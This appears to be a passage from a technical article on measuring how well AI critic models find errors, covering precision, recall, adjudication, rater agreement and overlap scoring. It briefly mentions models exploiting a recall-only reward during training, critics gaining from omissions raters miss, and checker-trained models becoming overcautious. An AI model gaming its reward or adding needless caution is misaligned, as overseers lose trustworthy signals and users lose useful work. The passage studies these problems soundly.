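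The adjudicators should not know who or what wrote a flag. The contractors who worked on CriticGPT tended to overrate critiques made from their own notes, and people may be just as biased for or against flags they know come from a machine. Mixing flags from several critics, including human ones, makes the source harder to guess.

Adjudicators also need good evidence, preferably more than the critic had. McAleese and colleagues print a critique of a short encryption program and note that at least one of the critique's comments describes a nonexistent bug. One comment is that the program throws away the tag that would reveal whether somebody had altered a message. Anyone who can read the code can check that. Another is that the program imports a library under the wrong name and risks a clash with an older, insecure library. To judge this, an adjudicator has to know how the library is packaged,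 or look it up. Adjudicators without time to do so may accept whatever sounds competent.

Judging each flag only as right or wrong loses information that the evaluator will need later. At least four verdicts are useful: "real", "nitpick", "false" and "undecidable", which is for flags that the adjudicators cannot settle with the evidence they have.

An author may reject a flag even if it is correct. Nguyen and colleagues had a model sort 283 comments that users of their reviewer had voted down. The model classed 38.5% as false, 17.3% as nitpicks, and 22.3% as correct points that the author had dismissed.

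Flags that experts cannot judge right or wrong should stay in the total when calculating precision. Suppose experts check all 300 of Critic A's flags and find 108 right and 162 wrong, but cannot decide on 30. The precision is then between 36% and 46%, depending on how many of the 30 are right. Leaving out the 30 gives 40%, which is accurate only if they are right as often as the others. There is no reason to expect that, because the undecided flags are probably the more obscure ones.

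*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 1,131 possible errors flagged by language models. The models checked each step that AI agents took in customer-support and data-analysis tasks. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then judged the flags. They could see everything the agent did, including the steps after the flagged one, while the models had seen only what came before it. In one case a model had flagged a reasonable intermediate step too early, a mistake that is easier to recognise once the later steps are visible.

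| Critic | Flags | Right place, sound reason | Right place, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| **All** | **1,131** | **49%** | **26%** | **25%** |

Overall precision is 49% if a flag has to give a sound reason, and 75% if finding the right place is enough. The lower figure matters more to someone who has to act on the explanation, while the higher one may be enough for someone who will check the flagged step anyway. Critics were told to flag even steps that were only inefficient or unnecessary, and the scheme has no separate verdict for nitpicks, so some of the "right" flags may be minor.

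The data scientists reviewed only what the models had flagged. Judging one task's flags took them 20 to 30 minutes on average, and looking for errors in the other steps would have meant repeating the critics' whole job. Their verdicts therefore can't be used to count the errors the critics missed. They can be used to compare the recall of critics that checked the same steps, because the unknown number of errors cancels out of the ratio. On the data-analysis tasks, GPT-OSS-120B with high effort wrote 33 fully correct flags and Qwen3 wrote 19, so if each flag describes a different error, GPT-OSS-120B's recall was 1.74 times Qwen3's. The two recalls would be 66% and 38% if those tasks contained 50 errors, or 16.5% and 9.5% if they contained 200.

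### When the adjudicators make mistakes

So far Critic A's adjudicators have been perfect. Suppose instead that they accept 95% of its right flags and 10% of its wrong ones. Of its 300 flags, they accept 114 of the 120 right ones and 18 of the 180 wrong ones, 132 in all. The measured precision is 44%. The evaluator can correct it with the same formula that corrects a catch rate for a matching judge's mistakes:

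true precision = (0.44 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.40.

The correction matters more when most flags are wrong. In the first section, Critic A also reviewed 1,000 answers, only 50 of which contained errors, and wrote 30 correct flags and about 214 wrong ones. The same adjudicators would accept about 50 of these 244 flags, so the measured precision would be 20%, when the true precision is 12%.

The evaluator can estimate the two acceptance rates by mixing in flags already known to be right or wrong. Accurate descriptions of planted errors serve as right flags. For wrong ones, the evaluator can use objections that a test or calculation has refuted, or a critic's flags on texts that specialists have confirmed to be clean. The adjudicators must not be able to recognise these control flags, and the wrong ones should be as plausible as the critic's own mistakes. Suppose the wrong control flags are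 so obviously wrong that the adjudicators accept only 10% of them, but they accept 25% of Critic A's wrong flags, which are more convincing. They then accept 159 of the 300 flags, or 53%, and the formula gives a precision of 51%.

Dividing by the difference between the two rates also magnifies chance variation. If adjudicators accept 95% of right flags and 10% of wrong ones, the interval becomes about 18% wider. If they accept 80% of right flags and 40% of wrong ones, it becomes two and a half times as wide, even if the evaluator knows both rates exactly.

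The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which flags the adjudicators misjudged. If an evaluator adds all 132 accepted flags to the reference list, 18 of them will be errors that do not exist, and the next critic will be marked down for correctly ignoring them.

### Flags on clean texts

If a text contains no errors, every flag on it is false, so nobody has to judge the flags. In the invented example, specialists had confirmed that 100 answers were clean before editing an error into each. If Critic A flags 22 of the unedited versions, its estimated false-alarm rate is 22%, with an interval from about 15% to 31%. The true rate is 22.5%. An evaluator who skipped the specialists and assumed that all 1,000 "flawless" answers were clean would count all 300 flags as false alarms and get 30%.

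In principle, this rate can also be used to estimate how many errors a critic missed. If 180 of Critic A's flags on the 1,000 answers are wrong, and it wrongly flags 22% of clean answers, there should be about 180/0.22 = 818 clean answers. The other 182 contain errors, so recall is 120/182, or 66%. But this estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. At 31%, the top of the interval, recall would be 29%, and at 15% the calculation gives 1,200 clean answers, which is more than the total. The calculation also assumes that the specialists' 100 answers are as likely to be wrongly flagged as the other clean ones.

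With long texts even this test needs adjudication, because hardly any scientific paper is free of errors. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their twelve review systems on the original versions of their papers, which were clean only in the sense that nobody had planted anything in them. GPT-4.1 picked out the definite claims of error in each review, leaving aside tentative ones, and sorted them into four types. Each type went through a different check:

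- For a numerical flag, GPT-4.1 wrote a specific calculation to test it. A second call to the model confirmed that the numbers appeared in the paper, and a program ran the calculation.
- Mathematical flags went to software for computer algebra and for checking units.
- For a flag about a citation, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the cited paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided if they disagreed.
- On all other flags, three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google voted with the full paper in front of them.

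Each flag was judged confirmed, false or ambiguous. Most systems had fewer than 10% of their flags judged false. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, had 2.8% of 106 flags judged false in astrophysics and 4.0% of 99 in machine learning. These percentages are shares of flags, not of clean texts, so they are not comparable with Critic A's 22.5%, although the researchers call them false-positive rates. The other 97.2% of Skepthical's astrophysics flags include ambiguous ones, so that figure is an upper bound on its precision.

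Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were judged false in the checks, compared with 3% of general flags. A system can therefore get a low overall false-flag rate by rarely commenting on mathematics.

The share of false flags can also rise while their number falls. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 wrote 131 flags on the 15 machine-learning papers, of which 12 were false. With detailed instructions it wrote 69, of which 9 were false, so the share rose from 9% to 13% even though there were fewer false flags. Reporting both the share and the number per text makes both changes visible.

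It is less clear how far to trust these low rates. The mathematical check is part of Skepthical, so some of Skepthical's mathematical flags had already been through the check that later judged them. The three models that voted on general flags often disagreed. Their votes correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 between the judges matching flags to planted errors.

One of the researchers checked the model judges' work on one astrophysics paper, without seeing their verdicts, and agreed with 127 of 132. But this check covered only whether reviews had caught the planted errors. No person checked the verdicts on clean copies, so the two acceptance rates needed for a correction are unknown. When people reviewed 316 flags from Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5-based checker, they did not confirm about 17% of them. That was a different system on different papers, but the result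 is a reason not to assume that people would confirm the models' verdicts.

### Catching more by claiming more

When a critic flags more problems, it catches more errors but also produces more false alarms and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues measured both effects. Their form asked contractors whether a critique contained at least one nitpick and whether it contained at least one "fake problem", meaning an invented bug.

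These questions are about the whole critique, so longer critiques tend to do worse on them. If each flag independently has a 10% chance of being fake, a critique with two flags has a 19% chance of containing at least one fake problem, and one with five flags has a 41% chance, even though the individual flags are equally reliable. To compare critics that write different amounts, an evaluator also needs to judge each flag separately.

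According to the contractors' ratings, invented problems and nitpicks were less common in CriticGPT's critiques than in ChatGPT's, but much more common in both than in critiques written by people. When contractors edited a CriticGPT draft instead of writing from scratch, the rates fell between those of CriticGPT alone and people alone. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own.

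To control the length of critiques, the researchers used a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the answer, and the search exploits this format:

1. It forces the critic to begin a quotation, and lets it continue the critique in four different ways.
2. A reward model, which the researchers trained to predict contractors' overall ratings, scores the four versions, and the search keeps the best two.
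3. The search forces each of these to begin another quotation, so that the critic has to comment on something else, and again samples four continuations of each.
4. After four rounds there are 28 critiques: four from the first round and eight from each of the other three.
5. The search picks the critique with the highest value of reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

The length modifier determines how much a critique gains from an extra comment. Suppose a critique with three comments scores 2.0 and one with five comments scores 1.4. With a modifier of 0.2, the totals are 2.6 and 2.4, so the shorter critique ranks higher, but with 0.4 they are 3.2 and 3.4, so the longer one does. The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used the third setting for their standard version of CriticGPT.

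The four settings form a tradeoff curve. As critiques get longer, contractors judge more of them comprehensive but also find more invented problems and nitpicks. A developer can choose a point on this curve without retraining the critic. The same search improved ChatGPT's critiques too, but did not bring its false claims down to CriticGPT's lowest levels. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone at a similar level of comprehensiveness.

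Better instructions can also reduce false flags without lowering the catch rate. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a 471-word checklist with instructions of almost 6,000 words. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught about 53% of planted errors with either, but 19.3% of the flags it raised on clean copies were judged false with the checklist, compared with 5.2% with the long instructions. GPT-5.5 caught more planted errors with the checklist than with the long instructions (68.9% versus 61.3%), but a larger share of its clean-copy flags were judged false (17.1% versus 3.4%). On the machine-learning papers, the long instructions did not consistently reduce false flags.

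### How much a flag is worth

Choosing a point on the curve requires some idea of what a correct flag gains and what a wrong one costs. For OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues want findings that maximise

*p* × *B* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D*,

where *p* is the probability that the finding is correct, *B* the cost that a correct finding saves, *V* the cost of having a person verify it, and *D* the damage done by a false alarm. (The letters are not theirs.) Rearranging the terms shows that a flag is worth showing when

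*p* > (*V* + *D*) / (*B* + *D*).

Suppose a correct flag saves five hours of work, checking any flag takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour on needless changes. Checking flags then saves time overall only if more than 25% of them are correct. At Critic A's precision of 40%, the average flag saves 0.9 hours. But the evaluator who counted every unmatched flag as false would estimate the precision at 15%, conclude that the average flag wastes 0.6 hours, and switch off a useful critic.

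For a minor error that wastes only one hour if nobody catches it, the threshold rises to 75%. If missing an error wastes less time than checking the flag takes, even a critic that is always right should leave the flag out. The formula applies to each flag separately, so a critic with low average precision can still be useful if it can identify which of its flags are likely to be right and show only those.

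Trębacz and colleagues accepted lower recall in their deployed reviewer to get fewer false alarms, because they expect developers to stop using a tool that bothers them too often. The reviewer can also easily mistake an intentional choice for a bug, because nobody has fully explained the code's purpose. Developers can adjust the balance by instructing the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between.

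For automated checks during training, the researchers prefer the opposite balance, with high sensitivity and more false alarms. These checks can use extra information about the task, and nobody has to read each flag, so *V* is close to zero. If a false alarm also does little damage, say equivalent to 15 minutes, the threshold in the example falls from 25% to about 5%. The researchers therefore train the deployed reviewer as a separate task and warn that a single verifier used for both purposes could fail at both.

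CriticGPT falls between these cases. It is meant to improve training data, but people read its critiques, so each flag takes someone's time. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance is best for RLHF. Finding out would require collecting separate training data at each point on the curve and comparing the resulting models, which they considered too expensive.

The damage from false alarms in training also depends on whether they follow a pattern. Scattered mistakes mostly add noise to the training signal, but a model can learn from consistent ones. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained to satisfy an automated checker may become overly cautious. In the "/safedir" example, CriticGPT objected to a program opening a file only for reading. If a critic did this every time, training on its verdicts could teach the model to ask for write access that the task does not need.

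## Asking raters how good a critique is, and what their agreement shows

Checking flags one at a time leaves out qualities of the whole critique, such as whether it missed anything important or is short enough to be worth reading. Many evaluators therefore ask people to rate whole critiques.

### The CriticGPT rating form

The blind comparisons that McAleese and colleagues ran covered more than the known bug. Their form asked six questions about each of the four critiques, all on a scale from 1 to 7. Three of these, about the known bug, nitpicks and invented bugs, came up in earlier sections. The other three were:

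- whether the critique missed any clear and severe problems, from 1 (missing problems) to 7 (all problems mentioned), which is the comprehensiveness rating;
- how concise it was, from 1 (very wordy) to 7 (very concise);
- how good it was overall compared with the other critiques, from 1 (the worst) to 7 (the best).

Contractors also explained their ratings in writing, and a more experienced reviewer checked a random sample of their tasks (14% for the median contractor). The instructions for the overall rating were to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. These aims can conflict, so the rating depends partly on how a contractor weighs a real bug against an invented one.

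To compare critics, the researchers use only the order of the ratings within each set of four, because people rate more consistently within a comparison than across tasks. A critique rated 2 for comprehensiveness beats one rated 1, just as a critique rated 7 would. This removes the difference between strict and lenient raters, but the order doesn't show how good a critique is in absolute terms, since a poor critique can win if the others are worse.

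### Preference rates and Elo scores

A critic's preference rate against another critic is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. On natural bugs that an earlier rater had already found, the rates were:

| Comparison | Preference rate of the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractors | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractors helped by CriticGPT against contractors alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
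| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval is about half as wide as the usual 95% interval, which for the first row would run from about 58% to 67%. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, so the size of the models' lead depends heavily on the choice of bugs.

With many critics, a table of every pairing becomes hard to read. The researchers summarise the comparisons with Elo scores, a system familiar from chess. Each critic gets a score *R*, and the probability that a contractor prefers critic A to critic B is

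1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 91 points gives 62.8%, and a lead of 241 points gives 80%. A fitting procedure finds the scores that best match all the comparisons. Fitting only the three rates in the table, with the contractors' score set at 0, would give CriticGPT 91, contractors helped by CriticGPT 73 and ChatGPT about 1. The formula then predicts that contractors would prefer ChatGPT's critiques to human ones about half the time on these bugs, although the table doesn't include that comparison.

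Predicting raters' preferences from Elo scores assumes that quality lies on a single scale. The predictions fail if raters prefer A to B because it is more thorough, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it is shorter. Only the differences between Elo scores have meaning, so a score can't show whether a critic is good enough to use. CriticGPT beat the contractors overall even though it invented more problems than they did, so its lead doesn't show that each of its flags was more reliable.

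### What raters reward besides substance

McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects preference rates and may make models look better than they are. They also note that contractors may struggle to check a critique that makes obscure claims.

The effect of length on ratings is harder to judge. In one part of CriticGPT's training data, the models' critiques averaged about 310 tokens (words or parts of words) and the human ones about 126. Raters may be right to prefer a longer critique, since longer critiques tend to catch more bugs, but they may also mistake length for care. Even when the source is hidden, a rater who has seen many critiques could often guess from the length which one a person wrote. One check is to compare the critics again using only critiques of similar length.

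Contractors tended to overrate critiques that were based on their own bug descriptions, but they occasionally rated a model's critique as more helpful or more comprehensive. Those judgments are more convincing than most because the raters were biased toward the other critique.

In their study of summaries, Saunders and colleagues asked raters whether each critique was helpful, and also whether it was clearly and unambiguously so, to make sure that the critiques were not just nitpicks. Their best model wrote helpful critiques more often than InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI assistant, but much less often than people did. This comparison favours the human critics, because it included only summaries in which people had found something to criticise and left out any in which only the model could have found a flaw.

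### Omissions that the rater also misses

To rate a critique's comprehensiveness, a rater has to know what it left out. A rater who misses the same errors as the critique will think it is complete.

Let *c* be the share of critiques that really are complete and *r* the probability that a rater notices an omission. Raters call all the complete critiques complete, and also the incomplete ones whose omission they don't notice:

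share rated complete = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*).

In the invented example, Critic A names the error in 120 of the 200 bad answers, so 60% of its critiques of these answers are complete. Suppose a weaker critic names the error in 80, or 40%, and raters notice 30% of omissions, close to the 27% of hidden flaws that unaided readers found in the study by Saunders and colleagues. Raters will then call 88% of Critic A's critiques complete and 82% of the weaker critic's. These ratings overstate both critics' completeness and shrink the gap between them from 20 points to 6.

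The formula multiplies the gap between two critics by *r*, and a smaller gap takes more data to detect. With one rating per critique, an evaluator would need about 95 critiques from each critic to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 40%, but about 550 to detect the difference between 88% and 82%. The gap shrinks further if raters also complain of omissions in some complete critiques. If they did so for 10% of complete critiques, the gap would be 4 points.

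Clean answers make the ratings even less informative, because a critique can't miss errors in an answer that has none. Over all 1,000 answers, raters would call about 98% of Critic A's critiques complete, compared with 94% for a critic that never flagged anything.

Raters can also rank two critics in the wrong order if one critic's omissions are harder to notice. If raters notice 40% of Critic A's omissions but only 20% of the weaker critic's, they call 84% of Critic A's critiques complete and 88% of the weaker critic's. Training could cause this, because a critic trained to get high ratings gains nothing from pointing out errors that raters wouldn't notice it had left out.

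An evaluator can estimate *r* by taking thorough critiques, deleting the comment about a known serious error, and counting how often raters notice that it is missing. The true share of complete critiques is then 1 − (1 − share rated complete)/*r*. For Critic A this gives 1 − 0.12/0.3, or 60%. But the result depends heavily on *r*. The same ratings would give 40% if *r* were 0.2 and 70% if it were 0.4. The estimate is also reliable only if the known errors are about as hard to notice as the unknown ones.

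McAleese and colleagues gave contractors more help than this. In both test sets, the contractors saw a description of the known bug, so they could easily tell if a critique had left it out. The comprehensiveness rating therefore partly repeats the catch rate. It also covers other serious errors in the code, but to find those, the contractors had to rely on their own reading or on one of the other three critiques mentioning them.

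### Measuring agreement

When several people rate the same critiques, an evaluator can measure raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two raters read 100 critiques. They agree that 70 are complete and 10 are incomplete, and they disagree about the other 20. Their raw agreement is 80%.

Some of that agreement is luck, because both raters say "complete" most of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after Jacob Cohen, who proposed it in 1960, corrects for this:

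kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If the 20 disagreements divide evenly, each rater calls 80 critiques complete. Two raters who assigned that many "complete" verdicts at random would agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

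The correction matters most when one verdict dominates. If both raters call 90 of the 100 critiques complete and disagree about the other 10, with the disagreements again divided evenly, their raw agreement is 90%. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative. The two raters never agree that a critique is incomplete. Comprehensiveness ratings can easily show this pattern if raters rarely notice omissions.

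In the CriticGPT study, contractors agreed most often about whether a critique included the known bug. They agreed significantly less about comprehensiveness and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues suggest that the question about the known bug is more objective.

Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. Agreement was low for critiques of ordinary low-rated code from ChatGPT's training data, where they had no good description of a bug. It was significantly higher for code with an inserted bug and a description of it. The two sets of code also differ in other ways, so the description may not explain the whole difference in agreement.

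Ties also lower these figures, because when a contractor gave two critiques the same rating, the researchers picked one at random to count as preferred. If a third of the pairs involved a tie and the raters agreed on all the others, the measured agreement would be only 83%.

Saunders and colleagues found that raters agreed about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, no more than when comparing the summaries themselves. If chance agreement is 50%, this is a kappa of 0.5. The case for critics depends on the assumption that people can judge a critique more easily than the answer it criticises, and this result does not support that assumption. However, the summaries were not very hard to evaluate, so the result might be different for harder tasks. Agreement should be relatively high for code, which McAleese and colleagues chose partly because judgments about it are less subjective than those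 about open-ended conversation.

### Training on ratings that disagree

Low agreement can also make the critic worse if the developer trains it on the ratings. McAleese and colleagues trained some critics only on comparisons between critiques of unmodified code, which had no reference bugs. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs than critics trained with inserted bugs.

The researchers suspect that disagreement among the raters made the reward model worse. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of critiques, one is better because it names a serious bug. If raters choose the better one in only 60 pairs rather than 85, the training data show a weaker preference for naming the bug, and the reward model may give as much weight to some feature of style that raters prefer more consistently.

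Disagreement may not be the only cause. Many unmodified answers contain no serious error, so comparing critiques of them teaches a critic little about finding errors. The researchers also tested these critics using only GPT-4, not human raters, and people might not have found the same difference.

### Why raters can agree and be wrong

Disagreement limits how accurate raters can be. If one of two critiques is better and two raters disagree about which, exactly one rater is right. Two raters who agree on 75% of pairs can therefore have an average accuracy of at most 87.5%, which they reach only if they are right every time they agree.

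Agreement doesn't set a comparable lower limit on accuracy. If the same two raters were wrong every time they agreed, their average accuracy would be 12.5%. Statistical models can narrow the range, but only by making assumptions about how the raters' mistakes are related.

In the invented example, two pairs of raters read Critic A's critiques of the 200 answers with errors, and each rater notices 24 of the critic's 80 omissions. The raters in the first pair notice the same 24. In the second pair, each rater's chance of noticing an omission doesn't depend on what the other notices.

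| | Same blind spots | Independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 72% | 72% |
| Share each rater calls complete | 88% | 88% |
| Raw agreement | 100% | 83% |
| Kappa | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Omissions that at least one rater notices | 24 | about 41 |

The first pair would look far more reliable in a published evaluation, but the second pair would find more of the critic's omissions. Training the second pair until they agreed perfectly could make the evaluation worse if it mainly taught them to look for the same things.

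Saunders and colleagues warn about this problem, saying that their measures of summary quality are especially unreliable if raters miss flaws systematically rather than independently. There is good reason to expect this. When McAleese and colleagues looked at why contractors caught fewer bugs than the models, they found that contractors sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. Two contractors who don't know the library would probably both accept a critique that fails to mention a mistake in using it.

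Some disagreement is also useful information. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short AI-written texts that advertise hotels. They had between 19 and 22 usable judgments on each text, and the raters often disagreed about whether it contained an invented claim. They scored each text by the percentage of raters who saw an invented claim, rather than by majority vote, so that borderline texts got intermediate scores.

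An evaluator should therefore report agreement for each question separately, and test raters on some critiques whose correct rating is known. Low agreement is a good reason to distrust individual ratings, but even when agreement is high, the evaluator still has to check the ratings against those known cases.

### Scoring overlap with human critiques

Paying people to rate every new critique is expensive. Instead, an evaluator can collect human critiques once and score every critic on how much its critiques overlap with them. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of the critic's points that match the human list with the share of the human list that the critic matches. If *M* is the number of matches, *F* the number of points the critic makes and *L* the number on the human list, then

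F1 = 2*M* / (*F* + *L*).

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to train reward models that write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. Developers usually reward such models just for picking the right answer, but with only two choices, a model can easily do so for a bad reason.

The researchers labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and tested two ways of reproducing those labels with a language model. In one, the model judged the critique directly. In the other, it listed the main points, without nitpicks, of both the critique and a human critique of the same answers, then calculated how much they overlapped.

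| Scoring model | Accuracy when judging directly | Accuracy when using overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

All three models did much better with a human critique to compare against. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the best figure in the table runs from about 81% to 97%. Rewarding overlap during training also gave better results than rewarding only the right choice, which suggests the score is informative. The most accurate variant in the test used recall alone, but the researchers decided against it because models tended to exploit it during training.

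Wang and colleagues also report that models often pick the right answer while writing a flawed critique, in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But they counted critiques as flawed when they overlapped little with the human ones, so some may have named a real weakness that the human writer had not mentioned.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, score critiques differently. One model, trained on human critiques, writes a list of key points that a good critique should cover. A second model decides whether the critique covers each point correctly, misses it or gets it wrong. With *m*, *u* and *e* as the numbers of points in these three groups, the score is

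Keypoint-F1 = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

A critique that covers three of five points correctly, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it also contains four invented problems unrelated to the listed points, its score is still 0.67. The ordinary F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.46, because the critique now makes eight points instead of four. But F1 would fall just as far if the four extra points were real errors that the human critic had overlooked. Neither formula can reward a critique for finding a real error outside the list, because the first ignores such points and F1 counts them as false.

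### How good are the human notes?

Overlap is a sensible measure only if the human notes are mostly right. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) checked this in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, which compared language models with people at marking errors in texts. In one task, annotators read computer-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, and marked any passage that was badly written or not supported by the source data. The human annotators were drawn from the 50 crowdworkers, out of 230 candidates, who passed a qualification test.

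The researchers took 216 model annotations from this task and a second one, on propaganda, and judged them without knowing which model had made each one. They judged 49.5% correct. They then checked 108 human annotations from the first task by the same method and judged 45.3% correct. The fairest comparison uses the first task only:

| Verdict | Model annotations | Human annotations |
|---|---|---|
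| Correct | 52 | 49 |
| Partly correct | 14 | 4 |
| Wrong category of error | 13 | 17 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **108** | **108** |

A difference of three correct annotations could easily be due to chance. The more important result is that fewer than half of the human annotations were fully correct, and only 65% were right even if we count those that were partly correct or had the wrong category. These figures do not give the exact accuracy of a typical annotation, because the researchers sampled the models' annotations equally from every category of error, including rare ones. Only one researcher judged each annotation, so some verdicts may also be wrong.

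Measured in characters, the correct model annotations also overlapped with the human ones by only 24% if the error category had to match and by 51% if it didn't. A score based on overlap would have given the models little credit for much of their correct work.

Schmidtová and colleagues had similar trouble with crowdworkers who marked errors in the hotel texts. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, one of which was a text describing views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Experts examined 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. The researchers suspect that when workers couldn't quickly find a fact in a long hotel description, they marked it as unsupported. If so, many workers could make the same mistake on the same text.

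Two people marked errors in each text, so the researchers could compare two sets of human annotations. For the shorter hotel descriptions, the F1 between the two sets was 0.28, ignoring the category of error. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.27 with one set and 0.29 with the other, so by this measure it did as well as a person. But the researchers found that GPT-4o marked far too many errors, often for nonsensical reasons. The F1 scores didn't show this because the human annotations were too unreliable.

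In the invented example, readers had found 50 of the 200 real errors. Suppose they also wrote down 60 false ones, so 45% of their 110 notes are right. Scored against these notes, a perfect critic that flagged exactly the 200 real errors would match 50 notes and get an F1 of 0.32. A critic that reproduced the notes exactly would get an F1 of 1, although its precision and recall against the real errors would be only 45% and 25%. Before using human notes as a standard, an evaluator should have experts adjudicate a sample of them, as with a critic's flags.

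### A model's verdict as the answer key

When human notes are missing or unreliable, researchers sometimes let a strong language model decide what the errors are. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems and judge each step as it went. They had no human labels for the steps, so they used GPT-5 mini's verdicts as the reference labels.

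They checked this key against final answers, where the truth is known, and GPT-5 mini's verdicts were right about 90% of the time. They also compared it with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on one set of competition problems, and the two models agreed on 88.1% of the individual steps. If Claude is always right, GPT-5 mini accepts 88.3% of correct steps and recognises 86.4% of wrong ones.

A key with these error rates is less accurate than the rates suggest when most items are correct. In the invented example of 1,000 answers, a judge with the same error rates would list 173 of the 200 bad answers as containing an error, along with 94 of the 800 clean ones, so more than a third of its list would be wrong. Scored against this list, a perfect critic would appear to catch only 173 of 267 errors, or 65%.

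Critic A's result would depend on whether it makes the same mistakes as the judge. If their mistakes are unrelated, it appears to catch about 47% of the listed errors. If it flags all 94 clean answers that the judge wrongly listed as errors, it appears to catch 74%. Its true recall is 60% in both cases. This is a good reason to avoid a judge closely related to one of the critics, and to be careful with small differences in score. When GPT-5 mini's verdicts were used as the answer key, Xu and colleagues' model scored 67.4% and the best competing system scored 65.9%. Errors in the key could easily produce or hide a gap of that size.

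Claude may also accept some of the same invalid steps as GPT-5 mini. Checking final answers gives better evidence, but a judge may recognise a wrong answer more easily than a wrong step, and open-ended tasks may have no final answer to check.

*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests critics on tasks that combine text and images. GPT-4o writes a reference critique using a detailed checklist and a correct or reference answer. GPT-4.1 then scores other critiques from 0 to 10 by comparing them with the reference, which counts as an 8. Access to the answer should make the reference critique more reliable, but GPT-4.1's biases can still affect the scores.

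The researchers report that GPT-4.1 tends to give higher scores to longer, more elaborate critiques. This may have affected the scores of two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL. The smaller version judged 82.9% of responses correctly and the larger one 83.4%, but the smaller one's written critiques scored 8.2 on average and the larger one's 6.9. The smaller model may have explained its verdicts better, or it may just have written more. An evaluator can test a judge for this bias by having it score the same critiques once as written and once padded with sentences that add no new point.

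## Rechecking answers that raters had marked flawless

An answer that a rater marked flawless may contain an error the rater missed. Rechecking such answers tests whether a critic finds errors that people miss. Tests on planted or already found errors can't show this directly.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large subset of ChatGPT's training answers that one rater had marked flawless. Most of these answers were not code, although they had trained CriticGPT to review code. They used the version without the search procedure and took one critique per answer. When the critique identified a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractors said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave answers marked flawless a similarly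 poor rating only 6% of the time.

The two groups of raters read different kinds of answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a critique makes raters four times as likely to notice an error.

### What the two percentages measure

The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, not of all the answers marked flawless. The researchers do not state how many answers it flagged, but they say that their critics found hundreds of errors in this data. At a rate of 24%, at least 200 errors would mean that contractors reviewed at least 830 flagged answers, but we cannot tell from this how many answers the critic did not flag.

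Nobody can work out the critic's recall without knowing how many answers it flagged. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 flawless-rated answers contain an error and that the contractors' verdicts are all correct. If the critic flagged 100 answers, the 24% is 24 errors, a recall of 12%. If it flagged 500, the 24% is 120 errors, a recall of 60%.

The 6% is a share of flawless answers in general, but it is not the share that contain an error. If raters never mark down a clean answer, then

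share marked down = prevalence × share of errors that raters notice.

In the invented example, 20% of the 1,000 answers marked flawless contain an error. A second rater who notices 30% of errors marks down 60 answers, or 6%. The result would also be 6% if 12% of the answers contained an error and raters noticed half of them, or if 60% did and raters noticed a tenth. Raters may also mark down answers that have no error. If they do this to 2% of clean answers and notice 30% of errors, a result of 6% implies that about 14% of the answers contain an error.

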